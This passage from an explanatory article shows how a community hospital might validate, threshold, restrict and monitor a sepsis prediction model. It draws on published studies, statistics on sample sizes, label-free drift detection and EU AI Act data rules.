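Part of the difference between sites probably comes from when patients develop sepsis. At Emory, 71.5% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan. Earlier research suggests that sepsis is harder to predict when it develops during a hospital stay, often in patients with complicated illnesses.

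### Stating the intended use

Suppose a community hospital with 30,000 adult visits a year, about 3% of them involving sepsis, is considering the second version. It should first write down the elements of Parker's adequacy for purpose. The purpose is to start antibiotics sooner in adults with unrecognised sepsis. The users are nurses, who have time to check about 100 alerts per 1,000 visits. The method is to recalculate each patient's score every 15 minutes, alert a nurse when it passes the threshold, and silence further alerts about that patient for eight hours. The circumstances include how fast the laboratory works and how staff record what they do.

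These details determine which published results matter to the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new model without local training on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. Counting each patient once gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one, while counting predictions throughout the stay gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts per true one.

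The first method makes the model look better than it would to a nurse. For a patient who develops sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and leaves out false alarms on earlier days. A nurse can't ignore those alarms, because nobody knows in advance when sepsis will begin. Silencing alerts lowered the AUC further, to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could silence a later, correct one.

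The 0.62 may be unusually low. Wong and colleagues found prediction-level AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over a four-hour horizon, but their sites had trained the model locally, and Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay before averaging. Still, a hospital that plans to send repeated alerts should ask for results that count them.

The choice of patients makes a similar difference. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. The overall AUC was 0.89, but 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and many of these patients were presumably easy to tell from someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only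 0.75, which is the more relevant figure for a hospital that mainly wants to help patients on its wards.

Dutta and colleagues also compared three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under a definition derived from a federal hospital quality measure, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The share of encounters that counted as sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. The community hospital should therefore choose its definition before the test, or it may be tempted to pick whichever gives the best result.

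### Comparing the settings and testing locally

The next step is to list how the hospital differs from the hospitals where others have tested the model. Its sepsis rate is close to Emory's. If most of its cases also begin in the emergency department, Emory's results are a better guide than Michigan's. But if its laboratory is slow, many patients may have no usable score in the first hour. The hospital should also check whether its staff record vital signs, medicines and diagnoses the same way the other hospitals do, because fields with the same name can hold different information.

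Such a list shows where the model might fail, but only a test on local patients can show how often it does. The hospital can run the model silently, calculating the scores without showing them to staff, as Mass General Brigham and the Boston hospitals both did. This protects patients from an untested system and prevents alerts from changing how staff treat the patients in the test.

For a test on n randomly chosen cases that measures an accuracy of p, the usual 95% margin of error is about

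$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 cases and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. (Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use the measured accuracy, gives almost 7 points.) A sample of this size is enough for many decisions, but it is too small to measure what share of sepsis cases the model catches. At a sepsis rate of 3%, 400 visits would include only about 12 sepsis cases. If the model caught 60% of them, the margin of error on that share would be about 28 points. Overall accuracy would not show whether the model detects sepsis, since a model that never raised an alert would be right on about 97% of visits.

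To estimate the share of sepsis cases the model catches, to within 5 percentage points, the hospital needs about 369 patients with sepsis. That means about 12,300 visits, which would take five months. The hospital could shorten this by adding older sepsis cases from its records, but it would still need a representative sample of other patients to estimate the number of false alarms.

### Choosing what to do

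The test can lead to five decisions.

| Decision | Finding that supports it |
|---|---|
| Use the model as it is | At the supplied threshold it catches enough cases with a manageable number of alerts, even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error |
| Recalibrate it | It ranks local patients well, but its scores correspond to different risks than elsewhere |
| Retrain it | It ranks local patients poorly, although the hospital's records contain useful information and enough labelled cases |
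| Restrict its use | It works well for some patients and badly for others whom staff can identify beforehand |
| Refuse it | No threshold gives acceptable results, or staff could not act on the alerts |

Suppose the supplied threshold is 25, the value that Epic recommended for an initial evaluation in Boston, and the model catches only 45% of the hospital's sepsis cases. At a threshold of 18, it catches 60% and raises false alarms on 6% of the other patients. Out of 1,000 visits, it flags 18 patients with sepsis and 58 without it. The nurses can handle these 76 alerts, so the hospital lowers the threshold. If the model had raised false alarms on 17% of the other patients, as it did at Michigan, it would have produced 183 alerts, more than the nurses could handle.

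Moving a threshold is the simplest way to adjust a model. If doctors want to read the score as a probability, the hospital also has to recalibrate it. The odds correction for label shift is enough if only the sepsis rate differs. Neither moving the threshold nor recalibrating improves how the model ranks patients. The hospital should also check the new threshold on later visits, because it chose 18 by looking at the test results.

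Retraining can improve the ranking, but it takes much more data. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters, which the community hospital would need more than eight years to collect. The benefit is also uncertain. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues tested only locally trained versions, and Tuttle and colleagues tested only the version without local training, so any difference in their AUCs could reflect differences between the hospitals as well as the effect of training.

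The evidence for restricting the model is better. At Mass General Brigham, its AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. If the community hospital finds the same pattern, it could leave the model off in intensive care, where nurses already watch patients closely. The hospital should not use the model for children, because all these studies were of adults.

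Epic sells a separate sepsis model for children, and its results give hospitals a reason to consider not using it. According to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*, researchers tested it on 166,943 emergency visits at eight New York facilities. It identified 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, and only 3% of its alerts were correct. It caught an even smaller share of cases among Black children, children under five and patients at smaller hospitals. A child without an alert had a 99% chance of not having sepsis, but parents could have been just as confident without the model, because about 99.9% of all visits did not involve sepsis.

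### Writing down the argument

The hospital should also record why it expects the test result to hold once nurses start using the model. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a method from psychological testing, where an intelligence score may support one conclusion about a person and not another. On this approach, validity belongs to the conclusion that people draw from a score. If M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A the additional assumptions and I the conclusion, the argument has the form

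$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

They propose four steps, which the community hospital could apply as follows:

1. **Define the inference.** Over the next year, the model will catch at least 55% of sepsis cases among adults in the emergency department and on the wards, with at most 100 alerts per 1,000 visits.
2. **Specify the conditions.** Next year's patients will resemble those in the test, the laboratory will return blood counts as quickly, the software will stay the same, and the Sepsis-3 label will match the cases that doctors care about.
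3. **Provide evidence for and against each condition.** Doctors review a random sample of records and confirm most of the labels. But the test ran from April to August, so it included no winter flu season.
4. **Constrain the inference.** The hospital limits its claim to the months before winter and plans a second test for December.

The narrower claim in step 4 needs its own check, so the steps form a loop. Freiesleben and Zezulka also note that any doubt about a condition carries over to the conclusion. The lack of winter data is a realistic problem. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance, but their study ran only from mid-March to the end of August.

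Mukundan and colleagues propose a similar document, called a Validity Case, which also states what happens if the justification fails. An institution might then narrow the permitted use, collect more evidence, withdraw its claim or reconsider decisions it has already made. For example, the hospital could agree in advance to switch off the alerts if they miss more than half of sepsis cases.

### Monitoring when the right answers are late or missing

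A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient has met the criteria for sepsis, but a bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower will default on a new loan, and a company may never discover some cases of fraud.

Outcomes that are known soon after a prediction can still be misleading. After a false alarm, a cautious doctor may order a culture and antibiotics. These orders are part of the Sepsis-3 criteria, so the alert can help create the label that makes it look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that this could have inflated their results, but found that sepsis rates had not changed significantly after the new version was introduced. Their sites had already used alerts from the first version, which made a sudden change in doctors' behaviour less likely.

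The community hospital also has only about 17 sepsis cases a week, so a weekly estimate of the share the model catches has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. Over three months the margin is about 6 points. A fall from 60% to 50% would therefore be hard to notice in less than three months.

Many organisations monitor the inputs instead, because they are available immediately. Drift detection compares the distribution of recent inputs with an earlier one and raises an alarm when they differ. It can show that patients are older than before or that a laboratory result has disappeared from the records, but not whether the model has become less accurate. Leest and colleagues point out that losing a whole group of columns may do little harm, while a short delay in updating another input can do a lot. Drift detection can also miss concept shift, for example if a new treatment prevents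 sepsis in patients whose readings on arrival look the same as before.

Some methods are designed to estimate the loss of accuracy without new labels. Importance weighting, which reweights old labelled cases to match the new inputs, assumes the population has changed. Optimal transport matches each new case with an old one and assumes the right answer has stayed the same, so it suits faults in recording. In Leest and colleagues' music-streaming example, optimal transport's estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.05 after the database fault but by 0.41 after listeners' behaviour changed. When both happened at once, importance weighting was off by 0.11 and optimal transport by 0.36. Assuming the score had not changed gave an error of only 0.06, presumably because the two effects partly cancelled out.

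Leest and colleagues recommend identifying recording faults directly and reproducing them in old data with known answers. If a broken connection to the laboratory removes the blood counts of 20% of patients, the hospital can delete the same share of blood counts from its silent test, reweight the cases if the mix of patients has also changed, and run the model again. The drop in performance is an estimate of the current loss and indicates how much the hospital would gain by repairing the connection. In their experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, treating recording faults separately from changes in the mix of patients generally improved both estimates. The method can only reproduce faults that somebody has recorded.

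Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models. Their method, D3M, trains a neural network whose last layer describes a range of plausible predictors instead of a single one. For a batch of m cases, it draws many predictors from this range and calculates how often each one disagrees with the main model. It then keeps the highest rate:

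$$\phi = \max_k \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big\{\hat y_i^{(k)} \ne \bar y_i\big\}$$

Here ȳᵢ is the main model's answer for case i, and ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the answer of predictor k. The developers first calculate φ for many batches of held-out cases from the old environment. If φ exceeds 12% in only one batch in 20, they set the alarm threshold at 12%, and a new batch at 15% triggers an alarm. With this threshold and weekly checks, the hospital should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

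Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on data that included heart disease records from several hospitals, the Camelyon17 tissue images and hospital records used to predict death within 14 days. They report that it raised few alarms when a shift did no harm and was competitive with standard methods at detecting harmful shifts. Once the network is trained, the method doesn't need the training data, which helps where privacy rules prevent a hospital from keeping that data. But an alarm signals only a probable loss of accuracy, not its size. The method's guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the environment changes, and predictors that agree can all be wrong. Hospitals therefore still need to check some patients' true outcomes, preferably for a random sample that includes patients without alerts.

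### Rules about where a model may operate

Engineers of driverless cars specify the environment in which a car is permitted to drive, called its operational design domain (ODD). The domain may be limited to particular roads, speeds and weather, and it includes everywhere only at the highest level of automation. Hodge and colleagues explain that any claim about the car's safety applies only within this domain. The developers support the claim with a safety case, a documented argument with evidence, which they have to maintain for as long as the car is in use. A company that wants to enter a new city has to check whether the city's roads, signs and weather fall within the domain. If they don't, the company has to extend the domain and provide new evidence.

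A model can fail even within its intended domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for the European market. Chinese traffic signs are outside its domain, but its detector may also fail to recognise a rare European sign, either because few of the training images showed one or because the developers chose training settings that maximised the overall score. A list of permitted roads would prevent only the failures with Chinese signs, so developers also need to test rare cases and monitor the car's inputs while it drives.

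The community hospital could define a similar domain for its sepsis model, such as adults outside intensive care who have had a blood count. Software can check these conditions before it displays a score, but it would be harder to check automatically whether doctors still order cultures for the same reasons as during the test.

The European Union's AI Act instead regulates the data. Under Article 10(4), the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems must take into account the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the systems are meant to be used, as far as their intended purpose requires. A company that sells a model to small community hospitals therefore could not simply assume that data from large teaching hospitals are enough. Mukundan and colleagues draw attention to Article 10(2)(d), which covers assumptions about what the data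 measure. Treating a billing code as proof of sepsis would be such an assumption.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws.

Article 10(4) also leaves room for judgement, because it doesn't say how closely the data must match the setting. A developer could include records from many small hospitals and still produce a model that works badly in one of them. Mukundan and colleagues note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology offers voluntary guidance, which recommends responding when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve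 Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, US hospitals have no general duty to report cases in which faulty AI leads to inadequate care. One hospital may therefore not hear about another's failures unless somebody publishes a study.
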